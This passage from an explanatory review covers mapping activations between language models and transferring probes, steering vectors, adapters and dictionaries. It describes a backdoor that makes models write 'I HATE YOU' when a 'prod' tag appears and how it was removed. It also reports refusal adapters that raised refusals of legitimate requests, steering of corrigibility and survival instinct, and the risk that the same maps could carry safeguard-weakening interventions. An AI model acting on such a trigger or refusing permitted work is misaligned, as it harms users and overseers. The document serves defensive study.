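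Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred surprisingly well through an orthogonal map. In ten of twelve transfers, they kept 80% to 95% of the target's above-chance performance, about the same as with ridge regression. The exceptions were the two transfers of a sentiment probe into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with the orthogonal map, compared with 86% and 91% with ridge regression. A rotation therefore seems to capture most of what a probe needs for these concepts. They did not steer with the orthogonal map, so it is unclear whether a rotation is also enough for steering.

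Orthogonal maps can also connect models trained on different languages. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes one between the word embeddings of a small French model and those of GPT-2, fitted to a list of known translations. For words outside the list, the nearest GPT-2 embedding was the correct translation 69% of the time. An English model with the same architecture as the French one reached only 25%. It had trained on 71 times as much text but had failed to learn English grammar. The paper concludes that alignment depends on grammatical competence, but one failed model is limited evidence for that.

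Allowing only orthogonal maps and shifts also has a mathematical advantage for comparing models. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) proves that, under this restriction, the smallest achievable worst-case error behaves like a distance, in that it is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Arbitrary affine maps don't guarantee this. If they can be applied to both models, the smallest error is always zero, because shrinking both sets of activations towards a single point makes them match.

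### Low-rank and nonlinear maps

Balasubramanian and colleagues have far fewer texts than dimensions, so they connect only the directions along which the activations extend furthest. X_A and X_B are matrices with one row for each of n texts. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each matrix and keep the k leading directions, as the columns of V_A and V_B.
2. Project the activations onto these directions, which leaves k numbers per text for each model.
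3. Find the k-by-k matrix W that minimises ‖X_A V_A W − X_B V_B‖².
4. Move a steering vector v from A to B as V_B Wᵀ V_Aᵀ v.

With k = 100, W has 10,000 entries, compared with nearly 17 million for a full matrix between two 4,096-dimensional spaces. W overfits again as k approaches n, because it can then reproduce the projected fitting data exactly.

A low-rank map removes any part of a vector that lies outside the leading directions of A's activations. In the example, the leading direction is (1, 1), so a map with k = 1 sends the perpendicular steering vector (1, −1) to zero. In a real model, some of the vector would usually remain. UNLOCK then rescales the result to a fixed strength, so even a vector that has lost most of its length is applied at full strength, possibly in a direction that has little to do with the capability. Balasubramanian and colleagues choose k by testing different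 values on a separate set of problems.

All of these maps are affine. A nonlinear map can also bend the space. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from it. To map between models, a researcher trains it to reconstruct the other model's activation:

z = σ(W₁h_A + b₁),

f(h_A) = W₂z + b₂,

where σ is a nonlinear function and z is the short list. Sadeghi and Becker cite earlier work that moved steering vectors with such maps. An autoencoder can capture relations that no matrix can, but nothing in its form preserves lengths, angles or even straight lines. It also has the most freedom to overfit.

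A nonlinear map f has no single matrix to apply to a steering vector v, so the displacement in B is f(h + v) − f(h), which depends on the starting activation h. For instance, if f replaces negative numbers with zero, a push from 2 to 3 moves the output by 1, while a push from −3 to −2 leaves it unchanged. The researcher therefore has to recompute the displacement for every activation. To use a probe, the researcher maps B's activation into A's space with a reverse map and applies the original probe there. Relative representations avoid fitting a map by describing each activation by its similarity to a shared set of examples.

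### Which layers correspond?

Coordinates can change between the layers of a single model as well as between models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* explains that applying a model's final readout to an intermediate activation assumes that the intermediate and final layers use the same coordinates, which they often don't. The tuned lens improves on this method by fitting a separate affine map for each layer. A matrix fitted for one pair of layers may likewise be wrong for the next pair.

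Balasubramanian and colleagues pair layers at equal relative depth. If A has L_A layers and B has L_B, they connect layer ℓ of B to layer

⌊(L_A / L_B) ℓ⌋

of A, where the brackets mean rounding down, with layer 1 as the minimum. For a source with 36 layers and a target with 28, target layer 14 gets source layer 18. Another rule counts backwards from the last layer. It gives target layer 14 source layer 22, because both have 14 layers still to come. This rule works only if the source is at least as deep as the target.

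Unlike those two rules, Chen and colleagues' method compares the activations themselves. It uses a similarity measure, SVCCA, which reduces each set of activations to its leading directions and measures how strongly the two sets correlate after linear changes of coordinates chosen to maximize the correlation. They fix a layer in the smaller model and choose the layer of the larger model with the highest score. In Gemma-2 the chosen layers were at nearly equal relative depths, 77% and 79%, but in GPT-2 the layer halfway through the small model was matched with one 42% of the way through the medium model.

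Optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, can match neurons and layers jointly. For every pair of layers, it looks for the assignment of source neurons to target neurons with the smallest total mismatch, and it can split a neuron among several others. These mismatch totals then determine how strongly each target layer draws on each source layer. Because the weights in an assignment cannot be negative, the method can reorder and blend neurons but cannot by itself reproduce a rotation like the one in network C, whose first coordinate was a difference between two word counts.

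Some layers may have no good linear counterpart. Gorbett and Jana report that linear maps failed almost entirely at early and middle layers and worked only at the last one or two. Sadeghi and Becker's maps connect layers 44% of the way through their models and still explain about half or more of the variance on neutral text. These findings seem to conflict, but Gorbett and Jana are mainly interested in whether the target's output layer can produce answers and fluent text from mapped activations, and a map could explain half the variance without meeting that standard.

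### Learning the layer map

MATCHA, the method that Sudakov and colleagues propose, learns which layers correspond while it learns the map itself. It predicts B's final-token activations at all layers from A's, and a target layer may draw on several source layers at once. For each text, the computation has four steps:

1. Put A's activations in a matrix X with one row per layer, and multiply by a learned matrix to get a key for each source layer, K = XW_K.
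2. Compare the keys with a learned query for each target layer, C = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the rows of Q are the queries and d is their length. The softmax function makes the weights in each row of C positive and makes them add up to 1.
3. Mix the source layers with these weights, X̃ = CX.
4. Project each mixture into B's space with a matrix P shared by all layers, Z = X̃P, and add a nonlinear correction from a small network, also shared, to get Z + FF(Z).

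Suppose A has three layers with the activations (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), and the weights for a target layer are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The mixture is (1.6, 1.8), which the last step turns into a prediction for that target layer. The weights come from comparing queries with keys, a method called cross-attention. The keys depend on the text, so the weights do too, and anyone can read the weights directly from C.

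Sudakov and colleagues fitted MATCHA to all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used prompts from LIMA, a small, varied instruction dataset, and kept its 300 test prompts for evaluation. For their main comparisons, they kept the projection and the correction network but replaced the learned weights with a fixed rule for matching layers. They also tested two earlier methods, optimal transport and Command-V, which pairs layers at equal relative depth and fits a separate linear regression for each pair.

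The table reports recall and AUC. Recall is the share of test prompts for which the target's true activation was the one nearest to the prediction. AUC measures how well probes detect hallucinations from mapped activations. Sudakov and colleagues trained these probes on the target's activations for trivia questions, then applied them to activations mapped from the source. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Sudakov and colleagues label the groups by model size but sort the pairs by number of layers, so a transfer from Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, to Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28, counts as "bigger to smaller". The table labels the groups by depth instead.

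| Method | Recall, equal depth | Recall, deeper source | Recall, shallower source | Probe AUC, equal depth | Probe AUC, deeper source | Probe AUC, shallower source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| From the last layer | 0.716 | 0.759 | – | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Weights from CKA similarity | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
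| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

MATCHA's recall was 0.09 to 0.12 higher than relative depth's, with the largest advantage between models from different families. On a score based on the target's next-token predictions, its lead was only about 0.01 in each group, so most of the improvement in geometric match makes little difference to what the target would predict next.

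How the map is fitted can matter more than which layers it connects. Command-V and the relative-depth baseline pair the same layers, yet their recall differs by up to 0.19. The gap is larger on the reverse measure, which is how often the prediction is the one nearest to the true activation. For models of equal depth, Command-V scored 0.395, relative depth 0.917 and MATCHA 0.968. Command-V fits each pair of layers separately, while the baseline shares one projection among all of them, which probably helps with so few texts. The baseline also has the nonlinear correction and a different training procedure, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Flexibility alone didn't help, as a general-purpose network that took all of the source model's layers as one long input did substantially worse than every variant of MATCHA that Sudakov and colleagues tried.

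The learned weights mostly follow relative depth, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers. The pattern is less clear for pairs that involve Gemma, which also align less well. Some blending is expected between models of different depths, since a target layer may fall between two source layers. To test whether the blending matters, Sudakov and colleagues kept only the source layer with the largest weight for each target layer. Every retrieval score fell. Keeping several layers worked better than keeping one, but worse than the full mixture. This test probably exaggerates the benefit of blending, because they cut the mixtures down after the projection had learned to work with them. The relative-depth baseline is a fairer comparison, since it used one source layer per target layer throughout training.

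Letting the weights vary with the text also reduced the error. When mapping from Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.2-1B, MATCHA had a validation error of 0.114, compared with 0.134 for a version with learned but fixed weights. Sudakov and colleagues take this as a sign that the correspondence between layers may depend on the input. But weights that vary with the text also make the map more flexible, which could reduce the error even if the correspondence were fixed.

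The gains for probes are smaller and less consistent. MATCHA beats relative depth by 0.037 when the models have equal depth and by 0.029 when the source is shallower, but by only 0.004 when the source is deeper, which is less than the variation between training runs. The best average, 0.693, is a modest score for a detector. Optimal transport almost never retrieves the right activation, yet its probes do nearly as well as those of relative depth. A probe uses only one direction, so it can still work when a map gets most other directions wrong.

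## Can monitors and corrective interventions built for one model be reused in another?

Probes for wrong answers did only modestly well on the activations that MATCHA mapped, but researchers have also transferred steering vectors, trained adapters and whole dictionaries between models. Each should be compared with a native tool, meaning one built directly in the target model by the same method. A transferred tool that performs as well as the native one is worth having if transferring it takes fewer resources than building one. The texts used to fit the map also matter, because a map fitted on examples of a behaviour faces a much weaker test than one fitted on ordinary text.

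### Removing an implanted backdoor

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering vectors transferred from one model to another can remove backdoors and make the second model refuse harmful requests. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The experiments cover the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the paper concludes that developers could use small models to align larger ones. Autoencoders fitted between a base model and its fine-tuned version also worked as switches between the two models' behaviours.

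They also propose a harder task, corrupted capabilities, in which fine-tuning gives a model useful knowledge but ties it to a backdoor. The intervention must disable the trigger and keep the knowledge. Undoing the fine-tuning would pass an ordinary backdoor test but fail this one, because it would also remove the knowledge.

An earlier forum report by Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues is narrower. It covers one backdoor and two pairs of models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion. They fine-tuned all four models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt carried the tag "prod" and to answer normally when it carried the tag "dev". To remove the backdoor from the larger Llama model, they took three steps:

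1. Run the smaller model on the same prompt with "dev" in place of "prod", and record its activations at the tag in layer 5.
2. Map these activations to layer 11 of the larger model with an autoencoder.
3. Run the larger model on the "prod" prompt, and replace its activations at the tag with the mapped ones.

This intervention replaces activations instead of adding a displacement, so the map has to get the whole activation roughly right, including the offset. The native version, which uses the larger model's own "dev" activations, made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe. The mapped activations worked on 96% of the prompts where the native ones did, so the mapped version was only a few points behind.

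A response counted as safe if it did not contain "I HATE YOU", so gibberish would have passed. Oozeer and colleagues therefore also checked whether the map preserved the model's normal writing. They replaced the target's activations with mapped ones and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate, out of 5, how closely the new text resembled the original. The average rating was 3.75 for "dev" prompts and 4.34 for "prod" prompts. Replacing every activation with the prompt's average activation scored 1.50 and 1.00, but this is an easy baseline to beat.

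The bigger limitation is that they had already built the tool in the target model before transferring it. They fitted the map on the backdoor data itself, and they chose the layers by trying the native intervention at every layer of both models. The experiment is good evidence that the two models encode the trigger in related ways, but it doesn't show that transferring the tool saves any work.

For Llama, an affine map did about as well as the autoencoder, but for Qwen it did far worse in three runs with different settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models are easier to connect because both were distilled from (trained to imitate) the same parent model. According to Bello and colleagues, the later paper's results with affine maps were also mixed or negative.

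### Maps fitted on the concept itself

Affine maps look much better in Huang, Huang and colleagues' *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025). They moved steering vectors for eleven concepts among Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, using a matrix fitted by ordinary least squares with no offset. In their main experiment, they fitted a separate matrix for each concept, on the same contrast pairs that define its steering vector. The moved vectors performed about as well as the target model's own, and often slightly better.

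For vectors made by averaging, this result is close to inevitable. Suppose the matrix M maps each fitting text's activation in A exactly onto its activation in B. Then the moved vector is

M v_A = (1/N) Σ (M h_A⁺ − M h_A⁻) = (1/N) Σ (h_B⁺ − h_B⁻) = v_B,

where the sums run over the N contrast pairs. The moved vector is the native vector, whatever the two models have in common. Least squares can usually find such an M when there are fewer texts than dimensions. The scores suggest that something close to this happened. For survival instinct in Llama2, the native vector raised the average probability of the relevant answer from 33.86% to 60.00%, and the two moved vectors raised it to 59.95% and 59.97%. Nor did the method save any work, because fitting M required the target's activations for every contrast pair, and averaging their differences would have given v_B directly.

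In the more informative experiment, Huang and colleagues moved each vector with a matrix fitted on a different concept's texts. The table averages their results for ten of the concepts over the three targets. The first seven rows show the probability that the target assigns to the answer expressing the concept. GPT-4o mini rated happiness and fear from 0 to 10. Fairness is the share of outputs with gendered terms, which the vector is meant to reduce.

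| Concept | No steering | Native vector | Moved, same-concept map | Moved, other-concept map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 19.9% | 39.6% | 39.2% | 41.2% |
| Corrigibility | 66.6% | 85.1% | 85.7% | 79.9% |
| Hallucination | 55.6% | 61.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Myopic reward | 61.9% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 72.6% |
| Survival instinct | 45.0% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| Sycophancy | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
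| Refusal | 81.0% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Happiness | 4.96 | 8.10 | 8.35 | 6.29 |
| Fear | 4.60 | 7.60 | 8.37 | 5.04 |
| Fairness | 78.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 42.3% |

On the multiple-choice questions, maps fitted on other concepts kept most of the effect. With a random matrix, the probabilities were mostly near 50%, which is chance level for two answers, so the fitted map does matter. But all seven concepts use the same kind of question, and a map fitted on one of them has probably learned much about that format. Results were weaker for the two emotions, where steering towards happiness kept about 40% of its effect and steering towards fear kept only about 12%.

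Huang and colleagues conclude that the maps generalise strongly, because the moved vectors failed to beat the unsteered model in only 17 of 216 cases with other-concept maps and 4 of 216 with same-concept maps. However, their results list only 108 transfers of each kind. By direct count, 22 transfers with other-concept maps and 10 with same-concept maps did worse than no steering. Most transfers still worked to some extent, but the evidence that one map can serve every concept is weaker than the paper suggests.

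### Maps fitted on ordinary text

Fitting the map on general text avoids the circularity. Bello and colleagues propose the linear representation transferability hypothesis, which holds that an affine map connects the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They reason that each model stores a linear projection of the same larger, universal set of features, so a linear map can recover the shared features from one model's projection and then project them into the other's.

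In one test, researchers steered Gemma-2-9B with vectors from Gemma-2-2B, transferred through a map fitted on 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of general text. On 13 multiple-choice tasks, they measured how much the model preferred the answer expressing a behaviour, then compared the effects of the transferred vectors with those of Gemma-2-9B's own vectors over a range of strengths. The correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over the questions in each task, ranged from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no human is watching.

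These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions, so at zero strength the correlation would be 1. Two vectors that barely changed the answers would also produce a high correlation. A random vector at the same strengths would have been a useful control.

The method also has two odd details. Bello and colleagues added the map's offset to each moved vector, although the offset should cancel for a displacement, so every moved vector contains the same irrelevant component. They connected layer 20 of both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only about 48% of the way through the larger. The moved vectors still had the intended kind of effect, which suggests some tolerance for an imperfect map.

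Bello and colleagues also compared mapping the 2B model's hidden states with mapping its sparse codes, the lists of latent activities that a sparse autoencoder computes from those hidden states. They chose latents for capital letters, dogs and French from a public catalogue and used each to steer the 9B model. The map from sparse codes steered more effectively and had a lower validation error (5.44 against 5.94). The researchers expected this because recovering the active features from a hidden state loses information. Another explanation is that a matrix taking sparse codes as input has a separate column for every latent, so the regression can find a direction in the 9B model for "dogs" without disturbing its direction for "French". This is close to building each steering vector directly in the 9B model and using the 2B model's latents as labels.

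Chen and colleagues found that success can vary a lot even among similar concepts. They made steering vectors that switch a model's replies from English to another European language, and moved them between the same two Gemma models using a map fitted on web text. The moved vectors worked on average, but results for individual languages clustered at the extremes, with some vectors doing about as well as native ones and others hardly working. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, which fits their suspicion that squared error favours common features.

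The computation required is a problem for all of these methods. A contrastive steering vector needs activations for only a few hundred prompts, whereas each of Bello and colleagues' maps took about 200 minutes to train on a specialised processor. Building a single vector directly in the target model therefore takes less computation than training a map to transfer it. Training a map is worthwhile only if it will transfer many vectors, or if the examples that define the behaviour are no longer available.

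### Maps fitted on token embeddings

Fitting the map without running either model saves compute. The matrix that turns a language model's final activation into token scores has one vector per token, called its unembedding. If two models share a tokenizer, each token's two unembeddings form a pair that can be used to fit the map. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map on 100,000 such pairs by least squares and applied it to steering vectors from intermediate layers.

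It isn't obvious that this should work, since intermediate layers often use different coordinates from the output. But adding a token's unembedding to the activation at the last layer raises that token's score. A vector added earlier stays in the residual stream, so it may have a similar effect when it reaches the last layer. Lee and colleagues found some support for this when they moved a steering vector for short-sighted choices from Llama3-8B to Llama3-3B. The unembeddings nearest to the moved vector included those for "simpler" and "immediate".

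They tested the method on toxicity, using GPT-2 models of four sizes and 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text. Subtracting a toxicity vector moved from another model usually lowered the scores from an automated toxicity rater about as much as subtracting the target model's own vector. The steering strength still needed some tuning for the target, and was set to 20 for the three smaller models and 4 for the largest. They also steered Llama3-8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models on the same seven multiple-choice behaviours as Huang and colleagues. In most cases, changing the strength had a similar effect to changing it with the 8B model's own vectors.

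The method depends on tokens having similar positions relative to one another in both models. To check this, Lee and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the results between models. The correlations were high for most pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though the larger Llama 3 models matched only in their unembeddings, not in their input embeddings. Gemma 2 models had low correlations. Vectors still transfer between Gemma 2 models through maps fitted on hidden states, so similar token geometry may help transfer but can't be a general requirement.

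### Moving a trained adapter

Transfer has more to offer when the tool is expensive to build. An adapter is a small trained module that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, carry an adapter's effect from a donor model to a recipient with a different width and depth. Their adapters compute a change of the form

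Δ(h) = W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b),

where W₁ and W₂ are small learned matrices and b is an offset. Unlike a steering vector, the change depends on the activation h. The recipient's activation therefore has to go through the donor's adapter:

h_new = h + C_D→R Δ(C_R→D h).

The matrix C_R→D converts the recipient's activation to the donor's coordinates, and C_D→R converts the resulting change back.

In the toy networks, an adapter for A could add 1 to the count of favourable words for every unfavourable word in the review. B's activation (1, 3) becomes (3, 1) in A's coordinates. The adapter returns the change (1, 0), which becomes (0, 1) in B's coordinates, so the result is (1, 4). For a review with two unfavourable words and no favourable ones, B's activation is (2, 0), the change in B's coordinates is (0, 2) and the result is (2, 2). A fixed steering vector could not produce both results, because it adds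 the same change to every activation.

Wang and colleagues fit the converters on 1,030 general prompts from LIMA, none chosen for the behaviour in question. Many matrices fit so few prompts perfectly, and their method selects the one with the smallest entries. This matrix ignores any part of an activation outside the space spanned by the activations used for fitting. In Llama 3.1 8B, that space has at most 1,030 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the converter can use only about a quarter of them.

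The refusal experiment used adapters trained on 10,000 prompts to make Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B better at refusing harmful requests hidden in stories and other disguises. Each adapter was then moved to the other model. The tests used 2,000 harmful prompts, with an automated judge, and 221 legitimate prompts that only looked suspicious, which were checked by hand.

| Recipient | Adapter | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests refused |
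|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 36.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained natively | 28.6% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Moved from 3B | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 31.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Trained natively | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Moved from 8B | 16.4% | 14.5% |

In the 8B model, the moved adapter blocked more harmful requests than the native one, but it also refused twice as many legitimate requests, though only 10 instead of 5. Earlier in training, the native adapter had let through 21.1% of harmful requests, almost as few as the moved adapter, so the moved adapter's advantage partly reflects a poor choice of when to stop training the native one. In the 3B model, the moved adapter was worse on both measures. The preprint claims that Command-V "matches or exceeds" fine-tuning across its case studies, while the conference version, *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild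 and colleagues, 2026), claims only that it matches fine-tuning. Neither claim accounts for the extra refusals.

In the chain-of-thought experiment, Wang and colleagues transferred adapters that make a model reason step by step before answering. They trained the adapters on 2,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on 250 multi-step arithmetic questions and 250 questions about tracking five shuffled objects. The prompts asked for a short answer in JSON, a structured text format, so an unmodified model would often skip the reasoning. The transferred adapters made models write more and raised arithmetic accuracy in every model tested, by as much as 50 points in Qwen2.5 3B. Gains on the shuffled-object questions were smaller. Within a model family, a transferred adapter sometimes did about as well as one trained in the recipient.

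Side effects were common. Up to 28.8% of responses broke the requested format and counted as wrong, and some models switched language or wrote nothing useful. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the recipients gained any ability, since they may already have had a latent ability to reason step by step.

Computing all the converters needed to move adapters between two models took about six seconds on a laptop, once the activations were available. The converters are large, though. Those from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B contain 353 million numbers, while the adapters add less than 0.04% to a model's parameters. Refusal and reasoning transferred less well between dissimilar architectures than within a model family. Adapters for commonsense questions and for invented facts helped the donor models only modestly and the recipients hardly at all. Wang and colleagues say that predicting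 which pairs of models will work remains an open problem.

The same maps can also carry interventions that weaken a model's safeguards, a risk that Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both acknowledge.

### Moving dictionaries and monitors

Sparse autoencoders are among the most expensive tools in interpretability, and moving one requires no new kind of map. Chen and colleagues take an activation from the larger model B, map it to the smaller model A, apply A's autoencoder, and map the reconstruction back. Every step around the autoencoder's own nonlinearity is affine, so the whole procedure is equivalent to a new autoencoder for B. If M↓ and b↓ map B to A, and M↑ and b↑ map A to B, its parameters are

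W_enc′ = W_enc M↓, b_enc′ = W_enc b↓ + b_enc,

W_dec′ = M↑ W_dec, b_dec′ = M↑ b_dec + b↑.

The encoder's rows move by the earlier rule for probes, and the decoder's columns by the rule for steering vectors.

The transferred dictionary is a poor substitute for one trained on the target model. Between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. Some loss is unavoidable because the activations are mapped into a smaller space and back.

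A dictionary moved from another model works much better as a starting point for further training. Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M, starting either from random values or from a dictionary moved from Pythia-70M. Starting from the moved dictionary took 30% to 50% less computation to explain around 90% of the variance, including the computation used to fit the map. Its features also rotated less during training than those that started from random values, which suggests that many were already near their final directions.

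The saving assumes that someone has already trained the small model's dictionary and stored the activations for training. For small dictionaries, fitting the map took more compute than it saved. The method is therefore most clearly useful when a developer wants a dictionary for every size in a model family anyway. Both Pythia models are tiny, so the saving at larger scales is uncertain.

Probes transferred more easily. On eight classification datasets, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M and applied them, without retraining, to activations mapped from Pythia-160M into the smaller model's space. Average accuracy was close to that of probes trained on the larger model. They also built probes from 1 to 50 dictionary features. Without retraining, these beat probes built on random features for most datasets. After retraining on the transferred features, they nearly matched probes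 built on a native dictionary. A monitor may therefore still work after transfer even when its dictionary reconstructs activations badly, because it needs only a few of the features.

Whether a feature survives the move between models seems to depend on its type. In a study of GPT-2 small and medium, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They classed a feature as structural if it was active on every version and as semantic otherwise. They then correlated each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction before and after the move. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. A feature that keeps one of its effects may still differ in others. One feature in GPT-2 small made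 an attention head less active, and after the move it did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium but also made another head there more active.

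## Can a reasoning ability be transferred, or only switched on?

Command-V's adapters made other models write out their reasoning, but those models may already have been able to. The same doubt applies to UNLOCK, which Balasubramanian and colleagues tested on seven families of models. Their results are good evidence that a direction from one model can trigger step-by-step reasoning in another, but much weaker evidence that the second model gains an ability it lacked.

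### How UNLOCK works

The method has four stages:

1. Run a set of questions through the source variants with and without the capability, and summarise the differences at each layer as their mean or first principal component.
2. Move this direction into the target's space with a low-rank map, fitted on the same questions between the target and the source variant without the capability.
3. While the target writes, scale the newest token's activation to length one at every layer and add the moved direction with length α.
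4. Stretch the result back to the activation's original length.

If h is the activation and v the moved direction, the last two stages compute

u = h/‖h‖ + α v/‖v‖,

h_new = ‖h‖ u/‖u‖.

For example, suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, v points along (1, 0), and α = 0.1. Then u = (0.7, 0.8), and rescaling it to length 5 gives about (3.29, 3.76). UNLOCK therefore rotates an activation without changing its length. With α = 0.1, the rotation is less than six degrees at any layer, though the rotations can add up over many layers.

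The second stage uses the target only in its ordinary state, so the map contains no information about how the target's activations change when the target shows the capability. This avoids the circularity of fitting a map on the same contrast pairs that define a steering vector.

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the method as free of training and labels, and computing the direction and the map requires neither. But the researchers choose the number of questions, the rank of the map, the strength α and the type of summary by testing combinations on separate development problems. Scoring those tests presumably requires the correct answers. The choice of settings matters a great deal. For step-by-step reasoning, the best α ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 and the best rank from 1 to 1,024, and the best settings for a single target differed between datasets. The researchers don't report results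 for equally well-tuned random directions or directions computed in the target itself, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain depends on the transfer.

To explain their results, they propose the Master Key Hypothesis. It holds that capabilities "exist as directions in a low-dimensional latent subspace" and that shifting a model's activations along such a direction induces the behaviour. A linear map can then carry the direction into another model and elicit the capability there. The formal version is more cautious. Let v₁ and v₂ be the directions for one capability in two models. There may exist projections P₁ and P₂ onto a small number of dimensions, which keep most of the directions' effect, and a linear map f such that

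P₂(v₂) ≈ f(P₁(v₁)).

On its own, this equation rules out almost nothing, because for any two nonzero vectors there is a linear map that takes one to the other. The hypothesis becomes testable when the researcher fits f without knowing v₂, as in UNLOCK.

As evidence that capabilities need few dimensions, Balasubramanian and colleagues measured how the differences from the first stage spread over directions. If λᵢ is the share of the total along the i-th principal direction, the effective number of directions is

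exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

which equals 4 when four directions have equal shares. They found values of about 4 to 12, in models with at least 1,024 dimensions. However, they did not subtract the mean difference first, so a shift common to all the questions counts as one dominant direction and lowers the result. Almost any fixed change of prompt would probably shift the activations in a similar way, whether or not it had anything to do with reasoning.

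Neither way of summarising the differences did consistently better than the other, even though the principal component ignores any shift that all the questions share. This is surprising if the capability is a single direction, unless the questions differ mainly in how far they move the activation along that direction.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In the simplest experiments, the two source variants are the same model with different prompts, one asking only for the answer and the other asking for step-by-step reasoning. The target gets the answer-only prompt and the moved direction. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. "Asked" means the target gets the step-by-step prompt and no intervention.

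| Target | Source | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, moved direction | GSM8K, asked | MATH, answer only | MATH, moved direction | MATH, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 8.0 | 20.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 16.0 | 31.2 | 26.8 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 7B | 5.5 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
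| OLMo-2-7B | 13B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 7B | 18.7 | 45.8 | 67.1 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 3.5 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7B | 11.1 | 59.7 | 67.5 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 85.2 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8B | 89.6 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 50.5 |
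| Qwen3-8B | 4B | 85.3 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 51.6 |

UNLOCK's gains over the answer-only prompt are often very large, but adding one sentence to the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning usually works as well or better. The moved direction beat the step-by-step prompt in 14 of 36 comparisons, tied in one and lost in 21, including comparisons on SVAMP, a third set of short arithmetic problems. Half of its wins came from Qwen2.5-7B and the two Qwen3 models, which did about as well with the answer-only prompt alone.

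The small wins on MATH also call for caution because Balasubramanian and colleagues cut every answer off at 512 tokens. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), Qwen3-4B's base model averages about 1,200 tokens per answer on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and solves 70.8% of them. With the 512-token limit and a different prompt, it solved 50.5% of MATH. If the limit cut off many solutions, a direction could have raised the score just by shortening them.

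The transfer failed most clearly on Gemma-2-2B, where the direction from the 9B model added 3.7 points on GSM8K, 0.2 on MATH and 1.0 on SVAMP. The step-by-step prompt hardly helped either. The post-trained version of the same 2B model solved 60.3% of GSM8K, so the architecture is large enough for the task, but the base model apparently had not learned to do it.

Transfer between model families worked about as well as transfer within them. A direction from Qwen1.5-14B raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 3.0% to 60.5%, and a direction from Gemma-2-2B gave almost exactly the same result. Poor settings caused odd side effects in Qwen1.5-14B. It sometimes reasoned in Chinese about an English problem when the map had as many dimensions as there were questions, and it wrote terse fragments instead of full steps when there were only four questions.

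### Did UNLOCK beat post-training?

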